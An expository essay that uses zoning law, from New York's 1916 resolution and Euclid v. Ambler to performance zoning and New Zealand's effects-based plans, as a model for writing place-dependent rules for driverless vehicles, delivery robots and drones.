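# Zoning as a model for specifying where autonomous systems may operate and how

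## What a place-dependent rule has to state

Under zoning law, a local government divides its land into districts and limits what owners may build and do in each. New York adopted the first citywide zoning resolution in the United States in 1916. Ten years later, at least 425 municipalities, home to more than half of the country's urban population, had zoning.

A zoning ordinance is one kind of place-dependent rule, a rule that changes with location and often with time or conditions. Governments now write such rules for machines that move without a human operator, including driverless taxis and the small robots that carry groceries along sidewalks. Zoning applies to private lots, so it does not govern these machines directly. In New York, a separate transportation department manages the streets. But zoning offers a long record of written attempts to specify in advance what may happen where.

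### Zoning in outline

A zoning ordinance has two parts, a map and a text. The map divides the city into districts, and the text contains the rules for each type of district. The City of New York's *Zoning Resolution* consists of 126 maps, 14 articles and 11 appendices. An owner finds the lot on the map, reads its label, such as R6B or M1-2, and looks up that label in the text. The New York City Department of City Planning's *Zoning Handbook* (2025) explains that the letter stands for a residence, commercial or manufacturing district, and the number after it ranks density or intensity. The city can therefore change what is allowed on a block by giving the block a different label or by rewriting the rules for its current one.

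The zoning text covers the size and shape of buildings, parking, and use, which is the activity on the site. New York lists more than 250 uses in its tables. A permitted use is one that an owner may start without special permission. A conditional use needs case-by-case approval from an official body. New York requires this for racetracks and drive-in theatres in its low-density, car-oriented areas. A permitted use can also come with conditions. For instance, a clothing shop may open in a neighbourhood commercial district only if it is no larger than 10,000 square feet.

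By-right approval, which New York calls "as-of-right", is approval that officials must give once an applicant meets the written criteria. Most new buildings in the city are approved this way. Applicants can predict the outcome, but the city's rules are very long because every criterion has to be explicit. Under discretionary approval, an official or board may approve the project, reject it or attach conditions, usually after a public review, so the applicant cannot be sure of the result beforehand.

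A variance is an exception for one property. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *A Standard State Zoning Enabling Act* (1926), a model law that many states copied, let a local board grant one where special conditions meant that literal enforcement would cause "unnecessary hardship" and the exception respected the spirit of the ordinance. Four of the board's five members had to agree. The act required uniform rules for each class of building within a district but allowed different rules in different districts, a difference the document describes as "the essence of zoning". The Supreme Court upheld zoning in the Euclid decision the same year.

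### Vehicles without drivers

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with nobody at the wheel. Regulators and companies take most of their vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineers' association. The taxonomy sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, by the division of work between person and machine.

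Three of these levels come up often. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and steps in when necessary. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures and limits, so the people on board are passengers and may sleep. A driverless robotaxi is a Level 4 vehicle.

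The levels describe what the manufacturer intended, and SAE International says that no test or set of tests can conclusively establish a system's level. A rule for "Level 4 vehicles" therefore depends on the manufacturer's own classification unless the rule provides another way to decide. Under *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, the department may rely on any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle counts, including demonstrations and media reports.

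A Level 4 system works only inside its operational design domain (ODD): the roads, areas, speeds, hours, weather and other conditions for which its manufacturer designed it. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by daylight, on prescribed roads. The manufacturer sets the ODD, and a footnote in SAE's standard notes that its limits may have more to do with revenue or risk management than with the technology. On its own, an ODD is a company's description of its product, and it gains legal force when a regulator approves operation inside it.

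A geofence is a software boundary that a vehicle or its operator uses to keep the vehicle inside or outside an area. It covers only the geographical part of the ODD, though people often confuse the two. Heavy fog can put a car outside its ODD even in the middle of its geofenced area. California's definition of the ODD follows SAE International's almost word for word but drops "geographical" from the list of restrictions. The list is open-ended, so location presumably still counts, but someone drafting a place-dependent rule would do better to keep the word.

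The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not continue its trip, for example on the road shoulder with its hazard lights on. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. California expects the manufacturer's safety case to cover the ODD, testing, fleet maintenance and the work of remote staff, among other things.

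### The rule as a function

A place-dependent rule can be written as a function. It takes a system, a place, a time and a set of conditions, and returns one of three answers:

R(system, place, time, conditions) → allowed, forbidden, or allowed with stated behaviour

Zoning fits this form. The owner's activity corresponds to the system, and the lot is the place. For the clothing shop above, the answer is "allowed with stated behaviour", and the stated behaviour is staying within 10,000 square feet. Time hardly matters in zoning because the answer for a lot usually changes only when the city amends the ordinance, whereas the answer for a vehicle may change by the minute.

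Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gave the ODD nearly the same structure. Each relevant feature of the surroundings is an attribute that has a value at a given time and location. A specification joins statements about these attributes with "and", and the function returns true or false. Shakeri's worked example is a system for motorways without pedestrians at up to 60 km/h:

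(road type = motorway) and (pedestrian present = false) and (speed < 60 km/h)

The formula returns "true" for a car doing 50 km/h on an empty motorway and "false" if even one pedestrian is present. The wording and the formula disagree even in this small example, because the wording allows "up to" 60 km/h and the formula requires less than 60. A car doing exactly 60 is therefore inside the domain under the wording but outside it under the formula.

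An engineer who wants to know whether a car is within its limits needs only true or false. Regulators need the third answer, because much of what they care about is how a machine behaves in places where they allow it. Stating the behaviour separately specifies in advance whether a car that goes too fast should slow down, pull over or call for help. If regulators fold the behaviour into the conditions, as Shakeri does with speed, the formula shows only that a car doing 61 km/h has left its domain.

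The drafter also has to decide whether the rule permits what it does not mention. Shakeri's basic assumption is that a system may use all road types if its specification does not mention them, though he notes that stricter assumptions are possible. The choice matters a good deal for a public rule, because things its drafters did not think of will appear while it is still in force. Until its recent reforms, for example, New York's zoning text had an entry for typewriter repair shops and none for recycling or composting.

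Often more than one rule covers the same spot. In New York an owner must satisfy every set of regulations that applies, and where they conflict the more restrictive one usually prevails. The 1926 model law had a similar clause. For the function, this means "forbidden" overrides "allowed with stated behaviour", which overrides "allowed". This ordering fails when two rules demand different actions. California lets emergency officials declare an "avoidance area", and the company operating the vehicles must then direct them to leave it or stay out. If a car inside the area has just stopped because of a fault, one rule requires it to leave and the other requires it to stay put. Neither is obviously stricter, so the drafter has to rank them.

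### A delivery robot on a school street at 3 pm

Auburn, Washington, prohibits operating a delivery robot in a school zone while children are present or while the zone's beacons are flashing. The ban applies at 3 pm on a school day when the beacons are flashing, but not at 3 pm in August when the beacons are off and the sidewalk is empty. The rule does not need to state hours, because these two conditions determine when it should apply better than the time of day would.

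Even when the inputs and the answer are clear, someone still has to establish the facts. A beacon is either on or off, and a city can keep a record of its hours. It is harder to establish whether "children are present". One child behind a fence may or may not count, and a robot whose camera misses a child in a doorway will treat the street as open. SAE International expects Level 3 and 4 systems to monitor and enforce their own limits, which would make the robot the first judge of its own compliance. Shakeri points out that the methods for such measurements are still largely unstandardised, including whether software should treat an object on the road as a point or give it a radius. A building inspector can check a backyard go-kart track a week after it is built, but a robot leaves the block within a minute or two. So the rule has to state whose measurement counts (the operator's log, a city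 sensor, an officer on the spot) and who can inspect it.

The rule also has to cover what happens at the edge of a permitted place or time. Suppose the beacons start to flash when the robot is halfway down the block. If it stops, it obstructs a sidewalk that is about to fill with children, and if it continues, it is operating in a forbidden place. There may be no detour, since Auburn also keeps delivery robots off sidewalks narrower than five feet and out of traffic lanes. For driving systems, SAE International says that a passing change in conditions does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD. Zoning also has rules for edges. One is the 25-foot rule in the New York City Department of City Planning's *Zoning Handbook Appendix*, which is crude but which an owner can apply with a tape measure. If a district line splits an existing lot and the strip on one side is nowhere wider than 25 feet,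 the owner can apply the larger part's rules to the whole lot.

A place-dependent rule must also state who may change it and how. LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* requires companies in Los Angeles to renew their robot permits every year, and the city's transportation department may adjust the requirements each time. Coral Gables, Florida, has less freedom. It has restricted delivery robots, but state law prevents it from banning them or limiting their number, the Miami Herald reported. A drafter who does not know which level of government has the power to make a rule can write one that is void.

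A fuller version of the school-street rule might read as follows, with invented figures. No delivery robot may enter the marked block while the beacons flash. A robot already inside must continue to the nearer end at no more than 3 mph and leave. The operator must keep its position log for 90 days, and any dispute is settled from that log and the beacon record. The city's traffic engineer may move the ends of the block after 15 days' public notice. Only the first sentence of this rule states the function, and the rest covers the edge, measurement and amendment.

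### Three ways to write the rule, and four tests

Use-based zoning divides a map into districts and lists the activities allowed in each. A performance standard limits a measured effect, such as noise or how long a vehicle blocks a lane, whatever activity causes it. An operating-domain permit is a regulator's approval to run one named system inside a stated ODD. California uses these permits for driverless cars. Auburn's rule belongs with use-based zoning because it covers a class of machine in a class of place, regardless of how well any particular robot behaves. Zoning codes mix these methods. New York, for example, also applies performance standards for noise and air pollution inside its manufacturing districts.

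Four tests help to judge a rule of any of these kinds.

A place-dependent rule has to be written so that someone can check compliance. Auburn's beacons make this easy, and its phrase "children are present" makes it hard. The rule also has to state what happens when a check finds a violation. The 1926 model law gave cities the power to stop the work itself, on the expectation that a builder would willingly pay a few hundred dollars in fines for a violation worth thousands.

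A rule should track the harm it is meant to prevent. Outside a school, that harm is a robot knocking a child over or forcing one into the road, and the beacons only approximate the hours when that is likely. On a Saturday with a football match, the sidewalk may be crowded while the beacons are off, and then only the vaguer condition protects anyone. Auburn joined the two conditions with "or", accepting some trouble in enforcement in return for a closer fit to the harm.

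People can sometimes comply with a place-dependent rule and still defeat its purpose. New York's limit of 10,000 square feet applies to each business, so a shopping centre can hold many small shops that together far exceed it. A robot company could comply with a school-zone ban by parking its fleet a few feet outside the line.

A place-dependent rule has to state how hard it is to change. The 1926 drafters warned that zoning without a way to amend it would be a "strait-jacket". They did not want amendment to be too easy either, because nobody has a reason to rely on an ordinance that shifts with every vote. If the owners of 20 per cent of the land affected by a change, or of the neighbouring land, signed a protest, the change needed the votes of three-fourths of the whole local legislature. A rule that is hard to change leads to delay, fees and lost votes, while one that is easy to change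 hurts whoever invested in reliance on the old version.

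## Writing the rule by permitted use

Under use-based zoning, an official needs to know only the type of activity and the site's district to decide whether the activity is allowed there, and doesn't have to measure smoke or noise. The same method works for autonomous systems if the drafter can sort them into types and divide streets or airspace into districts.

### How to build a use-based rule

The drafter starts by sorting activities into classes. The village of Euclid, Ohio, did this in a 1922 ordinance that a landowner then challenged before the U.S. Supreme Court. The Court's decision, *Euclid v. Ambler Co* (1926), describes six kinds of use district, U-1 to U-6. U-1 districts allowed single-family houses, parks and farms. Each later class allowed everything in the class before it and added more, ending with factories, junk storage and sewage plants in U-6. The village banned a further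 group of uses entirely.

The drafter then draws the districts. Euclid's council gave industry a strip about 1,600 feet wide along two railway lines and kept most of the land south of the main avenue for single-family houses. The district lines did not follow property boundaries, and they divided the 68 acres that Ambler Realty, the landowner in the case, held between the avenue and one of the railways. On the 620 feet nearest the avenue, Ambler could build nothing denser than two-family houses. It could also build apartment houses and hotels on the next 130 feet, and the rest was open to industry.

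With the classes and the districts settled, most of the rule fits in a table. This is a small part of Euclid's:

| Use | U-1 | U-2 | U-3 | U-4 | U-5 | U-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-family house | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two-family house | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Apartment house | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Retail shop | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
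| Warehouse | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Factory | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The New York City Board of Estimate and Apportionment's *Building Zone Resolution* (1916) divided the city into residence, business and unrestricted districts, and it treated unlisted uses differently in the first two. In residence districts it allowed only eight groups of uses, plus minor uses that customarily went with them. For business districts it listed forbidden trades, 44 of them after an amendment in 1917, from ammonia manufacture to tar roofing. Any other trade could open there unless its odor, dust, smoke, gas or noise made it "noxious or offensive", though manufacturing could fill only part of a building. A new kind of business that met these conditions could therefore open on a business street without asking permission, but not on a residential one.

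The drafter then identifies the conditional uses. New York's Board of Appeals could allow a garage in a business or residence district, after a public hearing, if the owners of 80 per cent of the affected street frontage consented, but it had to set the garage's maximum size. It could also license otherwise forbidden uses in undeveloped parts of the city for up to two years, similar to what a city now calls a pilot.

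Finally, the rule has to cover uses that existed before it. New York let an existing use continue even where the new map forbade it, but the owner could not enlarge the building for that use or spend more than half the building's value on altering it. Planners call this a nonconforming use. This avoids closing a working business overnight, but the map can be wrong for decades about how land is used.

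### Why a category is a proxy for harm

According to the LSU Law Center, New York's planners feared that new subways would bring more congestion, and the Equitable Building, finished in 1915 with 1.2 million square feet on slightly less than an acre, had cut off the light from several acres to its north. These worries explain the resolution's limits on height and bulk better than its separation of uses, which, according to the Skyscraper Museum's *The 1916 Zoning Law*, followed what several American cities had done in the previous decade. The clause about odor, dust, smoke, gas and noise shows most clearly why the resolution separated uses. The drafters expected the 44 forbidden trades to produce these things.

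That list includes garages for more than five motor vehicles and stables for more than five horses. The drafters gave cars, which were still fairly new, the same limit as the animals they were replacing. The limit took no account of how clean a garage was, but an inspector could count cars and had no practical way in 1916 to measure fumes.

Ambler objected to this kind of looseness. The company said its land was worth about $10,000 an acre for industry and no more than $2,500 for housing. Its lawyers accepted that a village could forbid real nuisances, but denied that it could choose among harmless uses and push industry off the best sites onto worse ones.

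The Court answered that whether something is a nuisance depends on its surroundings, and compared a nuisance to "a pig in the parlor instead of the barnyard". It agreed that a ban on all industry in residential districts would exclude harmless factories too. But it reasoned that a law may include "a reasonable margin to insure effective enforcement", and that in some fields good and bad differ so gradually that a legislature cannot define the boundary. If the classification was "fairly debatable", the village's judgement stood. Three justices dissented.

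This is the best defence of a use category, but the drafter should also weigh what harmless cases inside the margin lose. They lose less if the rules allow them elsewhere. The ordinance still allowed factories on most of Ambler's own tract. The Court also upheld the ordinance only in its general scope, and warned that some of its provisions might prove arbitrary when a village applied them to a particular site.

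A category can also reflect preferences that have little to do with smoke or noise. The Court was willing to keep apartment houses away from detached homes, saying that in such areas the apartment house was very often "a mere parasite" on the open space around it. That view concerns who should enjoy a neighbourhood, which an inspector cannot measure.

### Heavy driverless trucks in California

One of the reasons for zoning that the Supreme Court collected from state courts was that keeping heavy traffic on business streets makes other streets cheaper to build and repair. California's April 2026 rules apply a similar separation to driverless heavy trucks, but for safety.

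Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of those rules, a manufacturer may deploy such trucks only on specified routes that are legal for the truck's size, weight and load. The trucks may not use local roads with a posted limit of 25 mph or less unless the road is open to vehicles of that weight and lies on a direct route between hubs, carrier and shipper facilities, distribution centres, fuelling and charging stations, maintenance facilities, terminals "or other non-residential facilities".

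Suppose a truck drives from a distribution centre to a supermarket, and the last half mile is posted at 25 mph. The rule as worded allows the trip because both ends are non-residential. It does not allow the truck to deliver a sofa to a house on the same street. The truck also may not drive around the neighbourhood while it waits for a loading bay, because that is not a direct route.

According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the rule aims to avoid "unnecessary detours" through sensitive areas. The department considered residential neighbourhoods, school zones and urban cores more complex road environments and therefore more dangerous. This aim is weaker than keeping the trucks out, since a direct route may itself run past a school. The department describes a direct route as the most linear, geographically logical and efficient one. These qualities usually go together,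 but a straight road with eleven traffic lights may be slower than a longer one without any, and the department does not say which quality takes priority when they conflict.

The draft would have required companies seeking to test driverless trucks to submit every route and local road they meant to use. Companies objected that the list would be burdensome to maintain as their operations grew, and the department dropped the requirement, saying it would rely on safety cases, regular operating data and its power to demand information about incidents. For commercial deployment, however, the manufacturer must still send each local authority a list of the public roads its vehicles will use there, with a copy to the state. This helps towns, because an officer who sees a driverless truck on a 25 mph street can look up whether the street is on the list. To tell whether the trip was direct, the officer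 would need to know where the truck came from and where it was going.

Separate provisions cover detours. If police or road crews divert the truck, the company's remote staff must follow their directions. If the diversion conflicts with a height, length or weight limit, the truck must park legally while someone checks whether it can get through, and staff may not choose an alternative using only an ordinary commercial map program. A truck may take an alternative route for safety but not for commercial reasons, such as avoiding a traffic jam.

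The posted speed limit is a good proxy in one respect, because anyone can read a sign. But it closes 25 mph access roads in industrial estates, and the exception exists largely to reopen them. It also leaves open 35 mph roads lined with houses, and nothing in this provision corrects that. The restrictions apply regardless of driving record, so a manufacturer whose trucks have driven for years without a collision is barred from the same streets as a newcomer.

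### Sidewalk robots in San Francisco

San Francisco limited delivery robots to districts it had already drawn for another purpose. According to SFBay's *SF sets fees for sidewalk delivery robot testing*, Supervisor Norman Yee first proposed banning the robots from the streets altogether, citing the safety of pedestrians, older people and disabled people. After talks with the companies, Yee offered a compromise that would let them test in one type of district. Text deleted from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) would have made each robot trip a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, six months in jail, or both.

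As enacted, Section 794 of the San Francisco Public Works Code, *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks*, allows only testing, and only in PDR districts, which the city sets aside for industrial and repair work. The sidewalk must not be on the city's list of high-injury corridors, and it must have an effective width of six feet or otherwise leave room for disabled people to pass. Each company may test up to three robots, and the city allows nine in total. The robots may go no faster than 3 mph, and a human operator must stay within 30 feet. A permit lasts 180 days and can be extended twice, to a total of 360.

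The ordinance confined testing to small fleets in industrial districts. Section 794 also prohibits operating the robots on sidewalks for any purpose other than testing, so a company that completes a year without an incident still may not deliver groceries for money.

San Francisco's limits on delivery robots, written for a test programme for the robots of 2017, have become the standing rule. *San Francisco Grants Postmates Delivery Robot Permission to Test on Sidewalks* (Automotive Fleet, 2019) reported that the delivery company Postmates won conditional approval in August 2019 to run three robots for 180 days. That December the city created an Office of Emerging Technology to guide companies wanting to try new devices in public space. San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* page repeats the caps of three and nine, and its *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit*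 (2025) still has a box for the number of devices, marked "3 max." The city also continues to list appeals under Section 794.

Section 794 calls the districts "Production, Design, and Repair", but the planning code that creates them calls them "Production, Distribution, and Repair". The shared abbreviation probably makes the meaning clear, but drafters who use another law's map should copy its district names exactly.

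### Zoning the air for drones

The case for place-dependent rules is easy to see with drones, because the same flight can be harmless over a rail yard and maddening over a retirement home. Troy Rule, a law professor at Arizona State University, has argued for years that cities should zone drones. In *Drone Zoning*, Rule (2016) argued that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, lacks the local knowledge to settle conflicts between a drone and the people beneath it. In a shorter article with the same main title, Rule (2023) sorted planners' options into three types.

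Land-based rules govern where drones take off and land. A city might forbid commercial docking stations within 500 feet of a residential zone. Some towns have amended their existing zoning rules. Albion, Michigan, added drone centres to the table of uses for certain districts, and College Station, Texas, changed the rules of one district to accommodate Amazon's delivery drones. Radius-based rules restrict drones within a set distance of a protected place. Miami bans drones within half a mile of major sports venues during events, and Calabasas, California, bans them within 200 feet of a school unless the school agrees. Rule compares these to the ordinances that kept slaughterhouses and taverns a set distance from homes or schools before cities had zoning.

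The third type is a full zoning map for drones that labels every parcel. Areas around schools, prisons and power plants would be D-1, with strict limits. Mixed residential and commercial areas would be D-2, and industrial areas would be D-3, with the loosest rules. The rules could also vary by time. Rule suggests that a city could open D-2 areas on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., and let hobbyists and estate agents' photographers into strict zones on, say, Saturday mornings. He would keep conditional permits and variances. He would replace zoning's protection for existing uses with a long grace period before the rules take effect, which seems enough for a business that can easily move its drones.

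Popular Science's *The Future Of Urban Planning* describes a similar map that the urban designer Mitchell Sipus drew for the Chicago waterfront. It colours blocks of air like traffic lights. Green, over open space near a park and a fountain, is free to use. Yellow covers a large block of housing, where drones might be restricted by day but allowed above a certain altitude at night. An observatory is orange because its telescope works after dark, so drones might be restricted there at night instead. Soldier Field, the football stadium, is red, and a camera drone would need permission from the stadium and the league. Because the housing and the neighbouring observatory need opposite hours, a single city-wide curfew would be wrong for one of them.

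No American city can simply adopt such a map, because the FAA claims that it alone may regulate where and when drones fly. Some federal officials have treated even the air a few inches above the ground as navigable airspace under federal control. Courts have not settled the matter. Rule reads a 2017 decision in Massachusetts as accepting at least part of the FAA's position, but a federal court in Texas held in 2020 that federal law had not preempted the whole field. State law can also block such a map. As of April 2023, Rule counted at least 11 states with statutes that restrict local drone rules, including Florida, where cities may not regulate flight paths or altitude.

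Rule advocates drone zoning and is optimistic about enforcing it because drones could carry each city's map in their software and obey it, though this requires their makers' cooperation. He is more cautious about the law, and thinks land-based rules are the least likely to face federal or state objections because deciding what may happen on a lot is ordinary zoning. Those rules do little about a drone already in the air, so a city that relies on them has to regulate where drones take off.

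### A drone in the laboratory column

San Francisco did this in 2025, when the delivery company DoorDash wanted a warehouse at 1960 Folsom Street, in a PDR district, to develop delivery drones. It would build and test them indoors and fly some over the parking lot on weekdays, up to about 150 feet high, no more than two at a time and for at most 30 minutes each. The city's table of uses had no row for this, so in June the company asked the zoning administrator which row applied.

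The San Francisco Board of Appeals' *Notice of Appeal* (2025) contains the papers on DoorDash's project. The planning code defines a laboratory as a use "intended or primarily suitable for scientific research", with examples including engineering laboratories, development laboratories and cannabis testing facilities. In August the administrator decided that the project, including its outdoor flights, was a laboratory, which was a permitted use in that district.

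A local of the Teamsters union, which represents drivers and warehouse workers, appealed. It argued that flying drones outdoors matched nothing in the definition of a laboratory, and that the real purpose was parcel delivery or retail, which the code lists separately. DoorDash replied that no definition can list everything, that interpreting the code is the administrator's job, and that the district already allowed tow-truck yards, recycling centres and outdoor dining, all of which make noise. The company needed this last argument, about effects, because the word "laboratory" did not settle the dispute. The San Francisco Board of Appeals' *Rehearing Request for Appeal No. 25-036* (2025) records that the board rejected the appeal on 19 November.

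Less than a month later, the city's legislature changed the rule. Local News Matters reported that it voted unanimously to require prior approval for outdoor laboratory work in PDR areas for 18 months, except for chemistry, biochemistry and environmental science. A map in Mission Local (2025) had shown the proposed controls covering the PDR-1-G districts, the type in which DoorDash's building stands. Outdoor drone testing became, in effect, a conditional use. The Potrero View's *Interim Zoning Controls Imposed on Outdoor Drone Testing* reports that the controls run until mid-2027.

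Besides noise, supporters cited safety and privacy, but Supervisor Jackie Fielder, who wrote the measure, said the districts existed to preserve blue-collar jobs and that automation companies were taking them over. A furniture maker told the supervisors that workshops like hers had nowhere else in the city to go. Opponents thought the measure was hostile to innovation and doubted that it would protect any jobs. Both sides were arguing about what the district was for. The 2017 robot ordinance had put machines in the same districts, presumably because fewer people walk there, but by 2025 the districts' defenders wanted to keep machines out. A drafter who reuses existing districts also takes on the purpose they were created for.

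### When a use rule is enough

The strongest reason to write a use rule is that it is easy to check. Officials can tell whether a truck is on a 25 mph road, whether a sidewalk is in a PDR district, and whether there are four robots on it, without seeing the company's software or trusting its data. Checking becomes difficult only where the drafter has added a judgement, as California did with "direct route".

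Listing permitted uses makes a rule predictable, up to a point. DoorDash could look up the district before committing itself, and it had a written answer ten weeks after asking. That answer held for about four months. A table of uses is clear about the activities its drafters had in mind, but an official has to fit a new machine under the nearest definition, and that classification stands only until somebody objects.

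Rules written by permitted use don't account for differences in quality between machines. California's road rule and San Francisco's district limits each close the same streets to all the systems they cover, regardless of how well they perform. San Francisco partly makes up for this by letting the director of public works suspend or revoke a permit when testing causes problems, but nothing in Section 794 gives systems that perform well more room to operate.

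The Supreme Court's "reasonable margin" helps to decide when this matters. A crude category is acceptable when nobody can yet measure how safe a machine is, a mistake could kill someone, and the excluded activity has an alternative. Heavy trucks fit that description fairly well, because a human driver can still make the delivery on the closed street. Sidewalk robots at 3 mph fit it much less well, because a company with a safe robot is not allowed to do business on any sidewalk in San Francisco.

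A drafter can reduce the problem of new machines by naming the class after physical features that affect harm, such as weight, speed, or whether the machine flies, rather than after the owner's business. "Laboratory" described the work of DoorDash's engineers, but the neighbours were worried about what would fly over the parking lot. The controls that replaced the letter depended on whether the work took place outdoors.

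## Writing the rule by measured performance

A use rule might ban all printing works, even quiet ones, from a residential street. A performance standard might instead allow up to 50 decibels at the property line at night, and any business that stayed under that limit could open. Such a standard would also let a careful robot do more than a careless one.

The drafter has to state the effect being regulated, its limit, where it is measured and over what period. Sound from a small source in the open drops by about six decibels whenever the distance doubles, so a machine that produces 62 decibels at 10 metres produces about 56 at 20 metres and 50 at 40. It would break a 55-decibel limit measured at 20 metres but meet the same limit measured at 40. If the limit applies to an hourly average, a machine can comply even though it sounds a ten-second alarm loud enough to wake people nearby.

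### From factory smoke to housing

*The Effect of Zoning Systems on Plan Implementation*, by the planner Lane Kendig (2018), traces the idea to Chicago, which set standards for smoke, noise and other industrial pollutants in the 1950s. These standards let the city limit smoke directly, whereas New York's drafters had settled for counting the cars in a garage forty years earlier.

Bucks County, Pennsylvania, where Kendig was chief of local planning, extended the method to all development in a 1973 model code. The county's municipalities faced nearly 50 lawsuits that year over zoning that shut out apartments and other dense housing. Performance zoning allows every type of home in every district and limits how intensively an owner may build on each site.

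Kendig also wanted to get rid of hearings. He argued that boards with discretion over approvals tend to count the speakers instead of weighing the evidence, and that developers ask for more than they want so they have something to concede. Under performance zoning, a project that meets the numerical standards is approved by right. His fuller model code of 1980 added buffer yards, strips that separate a site from its neighbours. He put them at district boundaries, where he thought nuisances arise, and made them larger between less compatible districts.

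*Performance Zoning and Environmental Protection* (Nandhakij, 1984) describes the four ratios that most of these codes rely on. The open space ratio is the share of a site that stays open, and the impervious surface ratio is the share covered by roofs, paving and other surfaces that rain cannot soak through. Density is the number of homes per acre. For shops and factories, the floor area ratio is the total floor area divided by the area of the site.

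Performance codes still map a community into districts and list permitted uses, as Kendig acknowledges, but they rely more on numerical standards.

### One site, worked through

Bedminster Township's *Environmental Protection Ordinances (Performance Zoning)* still use Bucks County's approach and include a worksheet for calculating how many homes a site can hold. The owner first subtracts excluded land, such as road rights-of-way, to get the base site area. Each natural feature has a protection ratio, the share of it that must stay undisturbed. The ratio is 1.00 for floodplain, 0.85 for slopes of 25 per cent or more, 0.70 for slopes of 15 to 25 per cent, and 0.50 for woodland outside sensitive areas. Where features overlap, only the highest ratio counts. The owner then sets aside a fifth of the unrestricted land for recreation.

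This example uses a hypothetical 52-acre site in the township's R-3 district. Two acres are in a road right-of-way, 4 are floodplain, 10 slope at 15 to 25 per cent, and 12 are ordinary woodland, with no overlaps. The worksheet leaves the open-space ratio and the density blank, so the values used below, 0.40 and two homes per acre, are assumptions.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base site area | 52 − 2 | 50.0 acres |
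| Floodplain to protect | 4 × 1.00 | 4.0 acres |
| Slopes to protect | 10 × 0.70 | 7.0 acres |
| Woodland to protect | 12 × 0.50 | 6.0 acres |
| Resource protection land | 4 + 7 + 6 | 17.0 acres |
| Recreation land | (50 − 26) × 0.2 | 4.8 acres |
| Total open space | 17 + 4.8 | 21.8 acres |
| Minimum required open space | 50 × 0.40 | 20.0 acres |
| Net buildable area | 50 − 21.8 (the larger figure) | 28.2 acres |
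| Homes | 28.2 × 2, rounded down | 56 |

A level, treeless site with the same base area would have no resource land, so the 20-acre minimum would apply and the owner could build up to 60 homes. If 20 of its acres were floodplain, the limit would fall to 48. All three sites have the same label on the zoning map. An official can check each result against a survey without judging the character of the neighbourhood.

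The worksheet is still ambiguous. In the recreation step, the owner has to subtract "Total land with Resource Restriction", but neither of the totals above it has that name. One total covers all land with natural features (26 acres here), and the other covers only the part the owner must protect (17 acres). The table uses 26. Using 17 would raise the recreation land to 6.6 acres and allow the owner four fewer homes. A drafter who works through an example before adopting a formula will usually find this kind of ambiguity.

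The worksheet also measures acres rather than the harms themselves, which are flooding, erosion and the loss of woodland. The ratio of 0.70 is a judgement about how much of a slope a builder can clear without much trouble, and no later measurement of the stream below corrects it. A noise limit is closer to the harm it targets, but someone has to keep measuring the noise for as long as the machine runs.

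### Why performance zoning remained a supplement

Weinstein's *Performance Zoning* (1998) reviewed the method after 25 years and concluded that it had not revolutionised planning as some had predicted. But most communities that had adopted it kept it in some form, and others were still taking it up. Weinstein thought its greatest achievement was that ordinary zoning codes had absorbed its ideas and improved. Twenty years later, Kendig still described most codes as a blend of use districts and case-by-case approval.

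The Chester County Planning Commission, also in south-eastern Pennsylvania, cautions that performance zoning can require more technical expertise and a more involved review than conventional zoning. It also leaves homeowners and officials less certain about where dense development will appear, because a developer may build wherever the site meets the standards. Still, Newlin Township, in the same county, has used performance zoning since 1990, and other municipalities there use parts of it.

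Kendig claims the opposite about certainty, but he means a different kind. Under his codes, an owner knows what a site can hold, and neighbours are guaranteed a buffer even if the council later rezones the land next door. A homeowner still doesn't know whether the next building on the street will be a house or a block of flats. People on a street that delivery robots might use would have the same complaint, because a limit of 55 decibels would protect their sleep without letting them know whether the robots were coming.

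Kendig concludes that performance zoning is more efficient, certain and flexible than its rivals, but he based this largely on his own codes, so the conclusion deserves somewhat less weight. His claim about density is easier to test. He estimates that fixed minimum lot sizes let a developer reach only 80 to 85 per cent of the density a district nominally allows, because real sites have awkward corners and wet patches. A performance code avoids most of that loss by letting the builder cluster homes on the good ground.

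### New Zealand's effects-based planning law

New Zealand applied the idea nationwide. Its Resource Management Act 1991 told councils to manage the effects of activities on the environment. *The Demise of Effects-based Resource Management* (Counsell, 2023) explains that this principle is close to what economists call internalising an externality, which means making people bear the costs their actions impose on bystanders. If they do, the government has no reason to care what kind of business caused those costs.

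Ōtorohanga's council plan includes the rule "Any activity which complies with standard 2A is a permitted activity." Ashburton's plan instead lists the activities it permits in residential areas, including pastoral farming and home stays for up to five visitors. The Ministry for the Environment's *Effects Based Plan Research* (2017) compares the two approaches. In its example, a software company might open in a residential area under an effects-based plan because it makes little noise and few demands on the street.

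Few councils went as far as Ōtorohanga. Most kept some lists of activities and put more emphasis on effects. The ministry's researchers examined 12 plans that seemed likely to be effects-based and found that only five were. Even those five used zones, often under names such as "environment" or "effects area". Over time, plans also came to mix activity lists with effects-based rules as councils responded to appeals, settlements, national policies and unforeseen problems. Southland, one of the five, had already proposed replacing its plan with one based on activities.

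The Ministry for the Environment also listed practical drawbacks of effects-based plans. Finding out whether an activity needs consent can mean reading most of the plan, so front-counter staff cannot give a quick answer. Drafters have to think of every possible effect, because an undesirable activity becomes lawful if they miss the effect that makes it undesirable. They also need good information on how much of each effect a place can tolerate. The ministry noted findings that the effects-based plan had contributed to problems with amenity, the pleasantness of an area, in the rural parts of Waimakariri district. The researchers did not know which kind of plan produced better outcomes overall, and recommended a study to find out.

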